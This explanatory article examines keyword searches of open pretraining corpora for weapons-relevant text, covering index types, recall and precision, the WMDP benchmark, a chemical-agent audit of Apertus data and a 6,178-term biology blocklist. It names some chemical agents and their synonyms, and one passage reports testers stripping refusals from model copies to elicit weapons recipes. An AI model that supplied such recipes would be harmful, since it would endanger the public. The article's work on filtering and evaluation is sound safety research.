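# Keyword and phrase search for weapons-relevant text in open pretraining corpora

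## How a training corpus is searched, and how a search is scored

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, its pretraining corpus. Most of the documents are web pages, and the rest are mainly scientific papers, books and computer code. Because the web covers nearly every subject, the corpus also contains some text relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Researchers have searched for that text, usually with a list of words and phrases, some to measure how much there is and others to remove it before a model learns from it.

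Many developers keep their training corpora private. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia et al., 2023) names GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as models whose makers disclosed little about their training data. Most searches therefore use corpora that anyone can download. C4, The Pile, Dolma, DCLM and FineWeb are among the best known, and all five draw wholly or partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Outsiders can use a published corpus to study what a model learned from, or to train their own model on the same text.

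By Elazar and colleagues' count, C4 contains 365 million documents and The Pile 211 million. Researchers usually measure the newer corpora in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts Dolma at 3 trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, has about 1.4 trillion. Token counts depend on how a program splits up words, so The Pile has 286 billion tokens in one of these papers and 380 billion in the other.

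Reading C4 at one document per second, day and night, would take eleven and a half years. The people who publish these corpora have not read them either. Elazar and colleagues observe that publishers typically describe how they built a corpus but don't document its contents. When the team examined ten corpora, they found that more than 60% of the documents in The Pile were duplicates, largely because its makers deliberately repeated some sources. They also found a document that was an encyclopedia 28 million tokens long. Duplicates inflate any count of matches, and a document that long will match almost any list of search terms.

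### Audits and filters

A term list can be used to audit a corpus or to filter it. In an audit, a researcher searches for the terms, counts the documents that contain them and perhaps reads some, without changing the corpus. A filter runs before training and removes every document that contains enough of the terms.

Researchers can use the same word list to filter a corpus or to search it. C4's developers cleaned the corpus with a public list of obscene words. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) later counted words from that list, along with the names of chemical agents, in the training data of Apertus, an open Swiss model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 6,178 biology terms to filter a corpus.

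A filter has to pass over every document once anyway, so a program can check each one against the list of terms as it goes, and many processors can share the work. In an audit, someone tries a term, gets mostly irrelevant results, narrows the term and tries again. Rereading several terabytes for each attempt is impractical, so audits need a full-text index, a data structure that records in advance where every word or string occurs.

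Mistakes also have different consequences in an audit and in a filter. In an audit, a harmless match can be dismissed at a glance, if anyone checks the matches. A filter removes the harmless document from the training data. If the list misses a hazardous document, an audit's count is too low, whereas a filter leaves the document in the training data.

### Two kinds of index

The inverted index works like the index at the back of a book. Elasticsearch, the search engine behind both Elazar and colleagues' tool and the Apertus index, is of this kind. Take three short documents:

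1. "The mustard plant grows fast"
2. "Mustard gas burned the soldiers"
3. "The gas bill and the mustard jar"

The program first splits each document into words and standardizes them. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues strip out web formatting, put everything in lower case and replace accented letters with plain ones. The program then records every document and position where each distinct word occurs. It lists "mustard" at position 2 in document 1, position 1 in document 2 and position 6 in document 3, and "gas" at position 2 in documents 2 and 3.

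A search uses only the index until it has found the matching documents. The Boolean query "mustard AND gas" compares the two words' index entries and returns documents 2 and 3. The phrase "mustard gas" needs "gas" exactly one position after "mustard", which leaves document 2. Because the index records positions, the searcher can also allow gaps between words, which Elasticsearch controls with a setting called slop. In an example from Altemir Mariñas and colleagues, the phrase "climate change" with a slop of 1 also matches "climate and change", and a slop of 2 adds "climate action and change". Fuzzy queries tolerate a few wrong letters, which helps with misspellings. But lowercasing the text makes the nerve agent VX look the same as a variable named vx in code.

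The second kind of index, the suffix array, treats the whole corpus as one long string. Liu and colleagues, whose search engine infini-gram relies on it, explain it with the toy string "aabaca". A suffix is everything from some point to the end, so this string has six. In alphabetical order, with starting positions counted from zero, they are:

| Row | Suffix | Starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 |
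| 2 | aabaca | 0 |
| 3 | abaca | 1 |
| 4 | aca | 3 |
| 5 | baca | 2 |
| 6 | ca | 4 |

The right-hand column is the suffix array. Alphabetical order puts all occurrences of a string in adjacent rows. The suffixes that begin with "a" fill rows 1 to 4, so "a" occurs four times. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it and counts the rows from one to the other. It finds each of these two rows by binary search, which halves the remaining rows at every step, so 1.4 trillion rows take about 41 steps. On a corpus of that size, infini-gram counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average, and the length of the phrase hardly affects the time. The program can then use the starting positions in the matching rows to find the documents that contain the phrase.

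A suffix array is fast, but it finds only exact matches, so someone has to think of each plural, hyphenated form or different spelling and look it up separately. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues chose Elasticsearch partly for this reason, and they say that logical operators are also harder with infini-gram. That seems overstated, since Liu and colleagues list searches that join exact phrases with AND and OR among the supported queries.

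Disk space is the other constraint. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, estimate that an Elasticsearch index takes about twice the space of the text and a suffix array about six times. They switched to the FM-index, a compressed index related to the suffix array, which stores only a sample of the positions and computes the rest when a query needs them. It takes 0.44 times the space of the text, and they used it to index 46 terabytes, including The Pile, the main version of DCLM and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. Queries are slower than with a full suffix array, but counting a short string still takes less than half a second.

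Until recently, the choice was between flexible search and fast exact search. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to offering both. It pairs a suffix array with word vectors, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. For the query "olympics gold medal", the program lists words similar to "olympics" and drops those absent from the corpus. It extends the remaining words with words similar to "gold", drops the absent phrases, and does the same for "medal". Dropping absent phrases at each step keeps the number of candidates manageable. The program also allows for extra or missing words, and 95% of such searches over FineWeb-Edu finish within 0.28 seconds. The team tested it on paraphrases, information retrieval and leaked test questions. Weapons vocabulary may be harder, since word vectors tend to be poor for rare technical names.

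| Index | Exact phrase | Phrase with gaps | Inexact words | Boolean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch (inverted index) | Yes, after evening out word forms | Yes | Misspellings | Yes |
| infini-gram (suffix array) | Yes | No | No | AND and OR of exact phrases |
| infini-gram mini (FM-index) | Yes | No | No | No |
| SoftMatcha 2 (suffix array with word vectors) | Yes | Yes | Words of similar meaning | None described |

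### Recall, precision and prevalence

An index returns the documents that match a search, whether or not they are hazardous. The search flags a document that contains enough of the listed terms. **Recall** is the share of hazardous documents that the search flags. **Precision** is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. A **false positive** is a flagged document that is harmless. **Prevalence** is the share of all documents in the corpus that are hazardous.

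Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents and 1,000 of them are hazardous, a prevalence of 0.1%. Suppose also that a term list flags 95% of the hazardous documents and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Precision is 950 out of 50,900, or 1.9%, so someone who opened flagged documents at random would read about 54 of them for each hazardous one. Precision is low because the corpus has 999 harmless documents for every hazardous one. Although the list wrongly flags only one harmless document in twenty, that still produces far more false positives than true positives.

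With r for recall, f for the share of harmless documents that the list flags and p for prevalence, the general rule is:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Precision here would reach 50% only if f fell from 5% to about 0.1%, which would require a list about fifty times more selective. Overall accuracy, the share of documents that a search classifies correctly, is not a useful measure at such low prevalence, because a search that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

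Whether a precision of 1.9% is acceptable depends on how the list is used. As a filter, the list would remove nearly all the hazardous text by discarding 5% of the corpus, which a developer with text to spare might accept. In an audit, it would match 50,900 documents, and anyone who took that for the number of hazardous documents would overestimate it by a factor of more than fifty.

### The WMDP benchmark and its biology papers

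In the example, we know which 1,000 documents are hazardous, but nobody knows this for a real corpus. To measure recall, researchers therefore need a collection that experts have already sorted. In biology, they mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity for *The WMDP Benchmark*. One version of their paper has 4,157 questions. The version published at the ICML conference has 3,668, as does the copy in Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made test for language models.

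The questions test a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a public set of questions about how to make a weapon would itself help someone make one. Li and colleagues therefore asked about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, knowledge closely related to it, or single components of it. Experts removed questions they judged too sensitive, and two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question. The assumption is that a model without this nearby knowledge probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

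There is some evidence for that. The team had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and tested two models on them before and after unlearning, a kind of further training meant to erase selected knowledge. Both models did about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but only two models were tested, and the withheld questions were written through the same process as the public ones.

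According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to put the facts together. A middling score may mean very little, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

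WMDP's questions came with two document collections that are more useful than the questions for term searches. Both consist of biology papers from PubMed, a database of medical and life-science research. The "forget" set has 24,453 papers, including those used to write the biology questions, and the "retain" set has 66,360 papers on general biology. The names come from unlearning, which aims to remove a model's knowledge of the first set while preserving its knowledge of the second. Someone testing a term list can treat the forget papers as hazardous and the retain papers as harmless, then calculate recall and precision.

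One weakness of such a test is that every document in it is a scientific paper, whereas a pretraining corpus consists mostly of web pages, a mismatch that O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Another is that Li and colleagues used keywords to keep papers on the benchmark's topics out of the retain set. That probably removed many of the harmless papers most likely to match a term list, because they share vocabulary with the hazardous ones.

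Forget papers also make up 27% of the two sets together, a prevalence far higher than is plausible for a web corpus. If the invented list above again flagged 95% of the hazardous documents and 5% of the harmless ones, its precision would be 87.5% on these papers, compared with 1.9% on the invented corpus.

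## Counting chemical agent names in the Apertus training data

Both WMDP collections consist of biology papers, so they can't be used to judge a search for text on chemical weapons. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues published a search for such text in the Apertus training data in October 2025. They reported how many matches they found but did not sort any of them into hazardous and harmless.

Apertus is a family of language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first two models came out in September 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. The developers released the code that prepares this text, so anyone with enough disk space can rebuild the corpus and search it.

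The audit covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens. About 4.8 trillion of them come from English web pages in FineWeb-Edu, and another 3.6 trillion come from pages in other languages in FineWeb-2. Most of the rest is computer code. The Apertus developers had already dropped websites that opt out of AI crawling, replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and filtered out toxic text in nine languages, but none of these steps was aimed at weapons.

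Indexing, searches and trial runs together took 7,741 node hours on the Alps supercomputer, where a node is one machine. This is less than 0.1% of the computing used to train Apertus, and it consumed about 4.3 megawatt-hours of electricity. A small team can do this work if it has access to a supercomputer.

### The counts by language

The team picked 17 chemical terms by hand and searched for each as a phrase. They wanted to find text on a few poisonous agents and their precursors without matching general chemistry text.

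| Language | Matches (millions) |
|---|---|
| English | 2.96 |
| German | 0.58 |
| Italian | 0.23 |
| Spanish | 0.22 |
| Portuguese | 0.22 |
| Dutch | 0.12 |
| French | 0.12 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 0.04 |

The chemical agent names produced about 4.5 million matches, two thirds of them in English. The English web pages took 144 hours to index at roughly 10,300 documents a second, which implies about 5.3 billion documents, so at most one English page in 1,800 contains a listed term. The obscene-word list that C4's developers used produced 662 million English matches in the same data.

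The most frequent terms are the least informative. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues report exceptionally high counts for glycerine, nitric acid and hydrogen cyanide, and they acknowledge that most mentions of these substances have nothing to do with making weapons. Glycerine is an ingredient of soap, cough syrup and cake icing, and nitric acid is used to make fertilizer. Hydrogen cyanide can appear in pages about house fires, gold mining, cassava and comets. A list that includes glycerine would probably also catch general chemistry text.

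The team puts more weight on the rare terms. They single out two compounds that they consider unequivocally connected to chemical weapons. They found substantial counts for both outside English, and conclude that developers have to check training data in every language. The conclusion is sensible, but the counts are weak support for it. A rare name produces fewer accidental matches than "glycerine" does, but it still appears in dictionaries, safety databases and the lists of controlled chemicals that governments publish in many languages. Someone would have to read the matching pages to find out whether they are about weapons.

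Nobody has reported measuring the search's precision, the share of matches that are hazardous. If 90% of the English matches were hazardous, the corpus would contain about 2.7 million hazardous matches, and if 0.1% were, it would contain about 3,000. The published table would be the same in either case. Reading 400 randomly chosen matches would have been enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. Recall is harder to measure, and the audit includes no estimate of it.

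### Documents, hits and copies

The unit of the counts is uncertain, because Altemir Mariñas and colleagues variously describe the figures as the number of documents with at least one listed term, as "hits", and as raw occurrences. Document and occurrence counts can differ greatly. For example, a page that mentions nitric acid ten times and glycerine once is one document but eleven occurrences.

The fourth and most likely reading is that the count is the sum of the hits from a separate query for each term. In Elasticsearch, a hit is a document that matches a query. Three of the four researchers described an earlier version of their search program in August 2025, in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025), and that version runs a separate query for every term on the list. On this reading, the page in the example counts twice, once for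 each substance. Two of the 17 terms are names for the same compound, so a page that gives both names also counts twice.

On that reading, at most 2.96 million English documents contain a listed term. The 17 terms average 174,000 hits each, so at least one term must match 174,000 or more documents, which makes 174,000 the lower limit.

Duplicate pages also make the counts uncertain, mainly outside English. FineWeb-2-HQ, the high-quality part of FineWeb-2, deliberately includes up to eight copies of pages that were common on the web. The team found that about 68% of its European pages were duplicates, so each distinct page appears about three times on average. They built an index without the duplicates and reported its size and speed, but they do not say whether they used it for the chemical search.

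If the team searched the index with copies, the 0.58 million German matches include only about 0.19 million distinct ones. If they searched the index without copies, the training data contains about 1.8 million German matches, including copies. Both estimates assume that chemistry pages have as many copies as other pages. The count with copies matters more for what a model might memorize, and the count of distinct matches matters more for how much there is to read.

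Comparisons between languages are also hard to interpret, because the team prints its terms only in English and does not explain whether it translated them for the other searches. An English phrase would miss most French and German text about chemistry, since nitric acid is "acide nitrique" in French and "Salpetersäure" in German. Based on the sizes in the August report, 634 gigabytes of German text and 515 of French, the German pages have about four times as many matches per gigabyte as the French ones. Differences in wording seem a likelier explanation than Germans writing four times as much about these substances.

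The counts are also a poor measure of what a model has learned. Xu, Turki and colleagues describe a successor, Apertus 1.5, which continues training from the first models on a partly new text mixture, so the audit covers only some of its data. They describe filters that remove personal information and toxic language from the text, but mention none for weapons. The two versions of Apertus 1.5 answered 53.4% and 56.9% of the WMDP questions correctly, well above chance. Testers also made copies of the models, removed their tendency to refuse, and asked them for weapons instructions. The copies produced realistic-looking recipes, but the testers judged that none was sufficient for making a weapon at home or went beyond what is already on the web. This test excluded biological and nuclear weapons, which the testers considered impractical for a home attacker. They approved the release based on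 what the models wrote and did not use term counts.

### How the query type changes the count

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched for phrases. Another type of query could have given very different numbers, as the August report makes clear. In that report, the team ran a lexicon of slurs and curse words against FineWeb-2 pages in four languages, using several types of query. Swiss German was the smallest collection, at 113 megabytes, and the same 53 entries gave these averages:

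| Query type | What it matches | Average hits per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact term | A single word, exactly as typed | 15 |
| Phrase | All the words, in order and side by side | 21 |
| Any word | At least one of the words | 210 |
| Fuzzy | Words that differ by a letter or two | 520 |

The fuzzy average is 35 times the exact one. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the exact query returns nothing for entries of more than one word, which pulls its average down. The tenfold jump from phrase to any-word queries occurs because an any-word query needs to match only one word of an entry. For example, the German lexicon contains "halt die Fresse" (roughly "shut your trap"), and an any-word query for it matches every page that contains "die", German for "the". Similarly, an any-word query for "nitric acid" would match every page that contains "acid".

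The query types appear to differ much less on the three larger collections, probably because Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 hits by default. Every average for these collections falls below that limit. The German averages, for example, range from about 5,300 hits for exact terms to about 8,600 for fuzzy ones. Only the Swiss German figures are small enough to trust. The October counts reach hundreds of millions, so the team must have lifted the limit by then.

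A phrase query was a reasonable choice for chemical names, but its matches are not exact, because it compares words only after the index has standardized them. The index in the August report reduces English words to their stems, so a phrase search for one derogatory word returned pages from an investment company whose name is the stem of that word.

Removing accents and capital letters causes similar accidental matches. In the October audit, the obscene-word list produced 202.5 million French matches, and three words account for 94% of them. One is "péter", a vulgar word for breaking wind. Without its accent, it is identical to the first name Peter in lower case, so every French page about a Peter should count as a match. I expect this explains a good part of the French total, which is almost fourteen times the German one.

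A page can match a search term exactly and still not contain the kind of text the search was meant to find. The researchers also searched for "vaccines cause autism" as an example of misinformation, and the top results included news reports on court cases and a page explaining that vaccines do not cause autism. A page that names a chemical agent could similarly be a treaty, a war memoir or a guide for ambulance crews.

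### The many names of mustard gas

Chemical names are worse search terms than most words because one substance has many names. Mustard gas, a blistering agent used in the First World War, is an example.

| Name | Used by | Difficulty for a search |
|---|---|---|
| mustard gas | Newspapers, historians | Mostly finds history and news |
| sulfur mustard | Scientists, doctors | Misses the British spelling "sulphur" |
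| yperite, ypérite, iprite | French, Italian and older texts | Spelling varies between languages |
| Lost | German texts | In lower case, the same as the English word "lost" |
| H, HD | Armed forces | Also hydrogen and high-definition video |
| bis(2-chloroethyl) sulfide | Chemists | Several equivalent names, with varying punctuation |
| C4H8Cl2S | Chemists, databases | Other compounds have the same formula |
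| 505-60-2 | Regulators, suppliers | Mostly finds safety sheets and official lists |

The last entry is a registry number from the Chemical Abstracts Service, which assigns one to every substance it catalogues. It is the least ambiguous entry, but few people use it in running text.

The audit's list includes only one name for mustard gas, "sulfur mustard", so the audit does not count pages that use only the more common name. Many of these pages are histories of the First World War, so the omission may have improved precision. However, it also prevents the audit from measuring how much the corpus contains about mustard gas, or about any other listed substance with more than one name.

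Standardizing the text solves some of this. Removing accents makes "ypérite" and "yperite" the same word. Stemming probably merges "glycerine" with the American spelling "glycerin", but it would not add "glycerol", the name chemists prefer. It also does not merge "sulphur" with "sulfur", or either of them with "yperite". Whether the October index uses stemming is unclear. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues do not list it among their processing steps, but their example of a phrase search uses the stems "climat" and "chang".

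Fuzzy search would catch "sulphur", which is two letters away from "sulfur", but it would also produce more accidental matches, and it cannot connect names that look nothing alike. It would be better to have a program add all the synonyms listed for each compound in PubChem, a public database of chemicals. The search could also start with a longer list of substances. *SafeMol* (2026), a study of AI models that work with molecules, combined lists from regulators and earlier studies into one of 774 hazardous or regulated compounds, then standardized them through PubChem. Not all of these are weapons agents, since the sources include drug enforcement and environmental agencies, but the list is still much longer than the original 17.

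Searching for more names would raise recall and probably lower precision. "Lost" and "HD" are both names for mustard gas, and either alone would match millions of harmless pages. A person would have to decide which synonyms are specific enough to search for on their own. Even a perfect list would find only pages that name the substance, and most of those would be harmless.

### What the obscene-word list removed from C4

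Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used their chemical terms only for counting, but they hope such indexes will also help developers clean training data. At least one developer has already cleaned data by deleting every page that contained a word from a much older list.

C4's developers filtered the corpus with a list of obscene words originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. They started with web pages from April 2019 and removed every page that contained even one listed word. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this filter and compared the two versions.

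The list had reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (a 7.6% loss) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (a 21% loss). The removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that remained. A filter based on chemical names would presumably also be most likely to remove long documents, which in chemistry include patents, review articles and textbooks.

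Dodge and colleagues then had a program sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The 31% figure is approximate because the sorting was automatic, but it suggests that most of the removed pages were not the kind the list's users meant to remove.

The blocklist also removed some groups' writing more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model trained on tweets to estimate the dialect of each page. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic writers, compared with 6.2% for English associated with white writers. The model may misjudge longer web pages, but error alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The list was also especially likely to remove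 pages that mention sexual orientation, including some about subjects such as same-sex marriage. It also missed hateful or lewd text that contained none of the listed words. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists to filter web text.

Developers still use word lists to filter training data, though some now use them more carefully. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German language model for mobile phones. Its developers filtered web text with the German and English versions of the same list, but removed a page only when the share of listed words exceeded a threshold. A long medical article that uses the word "sex" once would therefore stay in the training data.

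## A 6,178-term biology blocklist and its measured accuracy

O'Brien and colleagues built a much longer list than the chemical and obscene-word lists above, and published its recall and precision. They work at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They focus on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals with further training. A model that was never trained on the relevant documents should be less able to answer those questions, even without the refusals.

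The filter had to cover both the pretraining and annealing data. The pretraining data was a deduplicated version of DCLM, with 409,935,485 English web documents and about 500 billion tokens. Annealing, the short final training stage on selected text, used another 89 million documents with 50 billion tokens. Half of those tokens are web pages, and most of the rest are scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and worked examples of tasks. The filter targeted the proxy knowledge that WMDP tests, which is biology close to weapons work. Below, a "proxy document" is one that contains such knowledge, and a "harmless" document is any other.

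### From papers to terms

The terms come from WMDP's forget papers, which stand in for hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues extracted the terms from 15,231 of these papers and set aside 2,444 others for tuning the filter and another 2,444 for testing it. These groups total about 4,300 fewer papers than the forget set contains, and the team does not explain the difference.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, listed specialized terms from each of the 15,231 papers. Its instructions were to list organisms, compounds, diseases, laboratory methods and abbreviations, and to leave out everyday English, words that all sciences share, and words that COVID-19 had made common, such as "pandemic" and "lockdown".

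This step collects all kinds of biology jargon, including terms that have little to do with weapons, such as the names of the liquid a virology paper's cells grew in and the kit used to extract the DNA. The team therefore narrowed the list in two ways. They first had Llama judge each term on its own for relevance to biological risk. They redacted the criteria from the published prompt, but the remaining text shows that a term only had to meet one of them, so the check leaned towards keeping terms.

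They then compared how often each term appeared in forget papers and in harmless ones. A term stayed on the list only if forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances. For example, a term found in 100 papers would stay if 40 of them were forget papers and go if only 39 were. The team tried several cut-offs on the tuning papers before settling on this one. (Their formal definition divides a percentage by a count, which would not produce a 40% share, but they do describe the result this way.)

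The training papers include almost four harmless papers for every forget paper, so a term equally common in both would have a share of only about 20%. To reach a 40% share, a term has to appear about two and a half times as often in forget papers as in harmless ones.

The rule's weakness is that it compares terms only across scientific papers. A virus that few botanists or cancer researchers mention passes easily, even if newspapers mention it every day.

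The final list has 6,178 terms, and the team published a random sample of 100. Some are viruses and virus families, as one would expect. Many others would be at home in almost any molecular biology laboratory:

| Term on the list | What it is |
|---|---|
| bioinformatics | The use of computers to analyse biological data |
| taq dna polymerase | An enzyme that copies DNA in routine laboratory tests |
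| firefly luciferase | A light-producing protein that researchers use as a marker |
| dneasy blood and tissue kit | A commercial kit for extracting DNA |
| microcephaly | A condition in which a baby's head is unusually small |
| coronaviruses | The virus family that includes the cause of COVID-19 |

The last entry is on the list even though the instructions told Llama to leave out "coronavirus". Presumably the plural slipped through.

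Such a list should be good at recognizing laboratory work on viruses and the immune system. It should be much worse at distinguishing vaccine research from research that could help a weapons programme, because both use the same enzymes, cell cultures and kits.

### Two terms, then a classifier

Because so many of the terms are harmless on their own, the filter flags a document only when it contains two or more listed terms. (One sentence in the paper says "more than two", but the rest of the paper and the blog post by O'Brien and colleagues say two or more.) O'Brien and colleagues do not say whether a term that appears twice counts as two matches. The check is a plain text lookup that runs on ordinary processors.

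The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. It flagged 9.36% of the annealing documents, or about 8.3 million.

The simplest filter deletes every flagged document. In the two-stage version, a classifier reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to delete. In the researchers' illustration, the blocklist flags a reminder to cover your cough because it mentions "pathogens", and the classifier lets it through. (Under the actual rule, one term would not have been enough to flag it.)

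The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team trained to recognize proxy documents by scoring text between 0 and 1. It can process only 8,192 tokens at a time, so the program splits longer documents into chunks. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the program deletes the whole document. A long document therefore has more chances to be deleted, just as it has more chances to contain two listed terms.

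The team preferred deleting too much to deleting too little, so they set the main threshold at 0.0105 and deleted a document if any chunk scored above that. They also tried a threshold of 0.5, which deletes a document only if the classifier rates some chunk as more likely proxy than not.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
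| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | Not reported | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The paper's main experiments used two filters, which the team calls strong and weak. The strong filter used only the blocklist at both stages of training. The weak filter used only the blocklist on the pretraining text but added the classifier for annealing, where it spared almost half of the flagged documents. The team replaced the deleted documents with spared ones so that the model would still see a similar amount of science. Neither filter used the classifier on the 34.5 million flagged web documents.

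The two-stage design takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building the filter and running both stages on all the text took 0.83% as much compute as training a model. About half of that was used to have a language model write extra examples for the classifier. Running the classifier on the flagged pretraining documents took about 0.2% of training compute.

Without a blocklist, the classifier would have had to process all 410 million pretraining documents. Scaling up from the compute it used on the 8.42% that the blocklist flagged gives an estimate of about 2.6% of training compute. The true figure is probably lower, because flagged documents are likely to be longer than average. The blocklist therefore saves at most a few percent of training compute, which is useful but hardly decisive for a developer who is paying for the training anyway.

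That saving limits recall, because the classifier never processes documents that the blocklist did not flag. However good the classifier is, the two stages together cannot have higher recall than the blocklist alone.

### The scores on WMDP papers

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on the 2,444 forget papers they had held back and 7,483 harmless documents, most of them general biology papers. A few of the harmless documents appear to come from WMDP's collections on other subjects, such as cybersecurity and law, which a biology blocklist should easily let through.

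To make the test more like web text, the team had a smaller Llama model rewrite each forget paper and some of the harmless papers as a lecture, an article and an exam. They kept all versions of a paper in the same group, so the test contains no rewrites of papers that supplied terms for the list. With the rewrites, the test has 9,782 proxy documents and 12,884 harmless ones.

The blocklist had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. These percentages and the published group sizes imply that it flagged 9,588 of the proxy documents and missed 194, and that it also flagged about 6,860 (53%) of the harmless documents.

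Proxy documents make up 43% of the test, so flagging every document would have given 43% precision and perfect recall. The blocklist's precision of 58% is not much higher, and the keyword screening of WMDP's harmless papers probably raised it.

In a second test, the team added 7,664 web documents from DCLM. These had no human labels, so Llama 3.3 70B labelled each one as proxy or harmless. Recall rose slightly to 98.21%, and precision fell to 44.02%. O'Brien and colleagues take the results as a sign that the filter probably catches the vast majority of proxy documents.

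### Why the recall does not carry over to the web

The second test can't serve as the missing check on web text, because the blocklist had already flagged all the added test documents and so could not miss any of them. These documents come from a set of about 75,000 flagged DCLM documents for which O'Brien and colleagues collected Llama's labels.

The published numbers support this. The table below is reconstructed from the group sizes and percentages in the paper, assuming the blocklist flagged every added document.

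| | WMDP documents | Added web documents | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 9,782 | 1,027 | 10,809 |
| Proxy and flagged | 9,588 | 1,027 | 10,615 |
| Harmless | 12,884 | 6,637 | 19,521 |
| Harmless and flagged | 6,864 | 6,637 | 13,501 |
| **Recall** | 98.02% | 100% | **98.21%** |
| **Precision** | 58.28% | 13.4% | **44.02%** |

Both figures in the last column match the published ones to the second decimal place. If the blocklist had missed even one of the 1,027 added proxy documents, recall would have come out at 98.20%. (The paper's overall accuracy figures are about a tenth of a percentage point lower than these counts imply. A test with some 80 fewer harmless documents would explain the difference in both cases.)

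Recall rose because the team added 1,027 documents that were certain to be hits, so the increase provides no information about proxy documents on the web that the blocklist misses.

In the first test, which produced the 98.02% figure, three quarters of the proxy documents are rewrites. The lecture and article prompts included an instruction to keep all technical terminology, and the exam prompt called for questions on technical knowledge likely to be unique to the paper. The rewrites therefore change the style but tend to preserve the words that the blocklist matches.

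The test does show that the blocklist doesn't depend on the format of a journal article. Even if all 194 misses were rewrites, it would have caught 97.4% of the rewrites. But the rewrites followed instructions to keep the terminology, whereas a forum post or a chapter for students may explain the same procedure in everyday words. The test provides little evidence of how often the blocklist would catch such text.

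The forget papers are also longer than the average DCLM document, which has about 1,200 tokens. The team trained models on these papers, and the token count for that training implies an average of more than 6,000 tokens per paper. A longer paper has many more chances to mention two listed terms, whereas a short web page could contain an important fact and only one listed term. The rewrites are probably shorter than the papers, which makes the result on them somewhat reassuring, but the study does not report their length.

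The test papers also come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms, so they cover the same topics. If WMDP omits a topic, the blocklist probably lacks its vocabulary, and the test has no documents that would reveal the gap.

Recall on the web depends on how many proxy documents are among the 375 million that the blocklist did not flag. Finding that number would require sampling those documents, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do.

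### Precision on web text

Llama's labels are much more useful for estimating precision, because precision depends only on flagged documents, which are the ones Llama labelled. O'Brien and colleagues do not report the blocklist's precision on web text, so the estimates below are calculations from their tables.

The classifier's training, tuning and test sets together contain all 74,865 labelled web documents. Llama labelled 8,538 of them as proxy, which is a precision of 11.4%.

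The blocklist had flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, removed 0.94%. If the classifications are correct, 11.2% of the flagged documents were proxy documents.

| Basis | Flagged documents | Judged to be proxy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's labels | 74,865 | 8,538 | 11.4% |
| Classifier at 0.5 | 34.5 million | 3.9 million | 11.2% |

The team trained the classifier partly on about 60,000 of Llama's labels, so it probably learned to repeat Llama's judgements about web pages, including the wrong ones. This makes the close agreement weaker evidence of accuracy.

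If the team drew the almost 75,000 documents at random, chance would shift the first estimate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Proxy documents make up 10.9% of the labelled web documents in the training group and 13.4% in each of the other two groups. That gap is too large for a random split, and the paper does not explain it.

A bigger concern is that Llama's labels may be wrong. The team prompted Llama to count borderline documents as proxy and to favour that label for technical text about COVID, and both instructions would raise the estimate. If Llama wrongly labelled one harmless document in twenty as proxy, the true precision would be about 7%. The team chose a prompt that did well on their tuning documents, but they do not report having a biologist check any of the labels on web pages.

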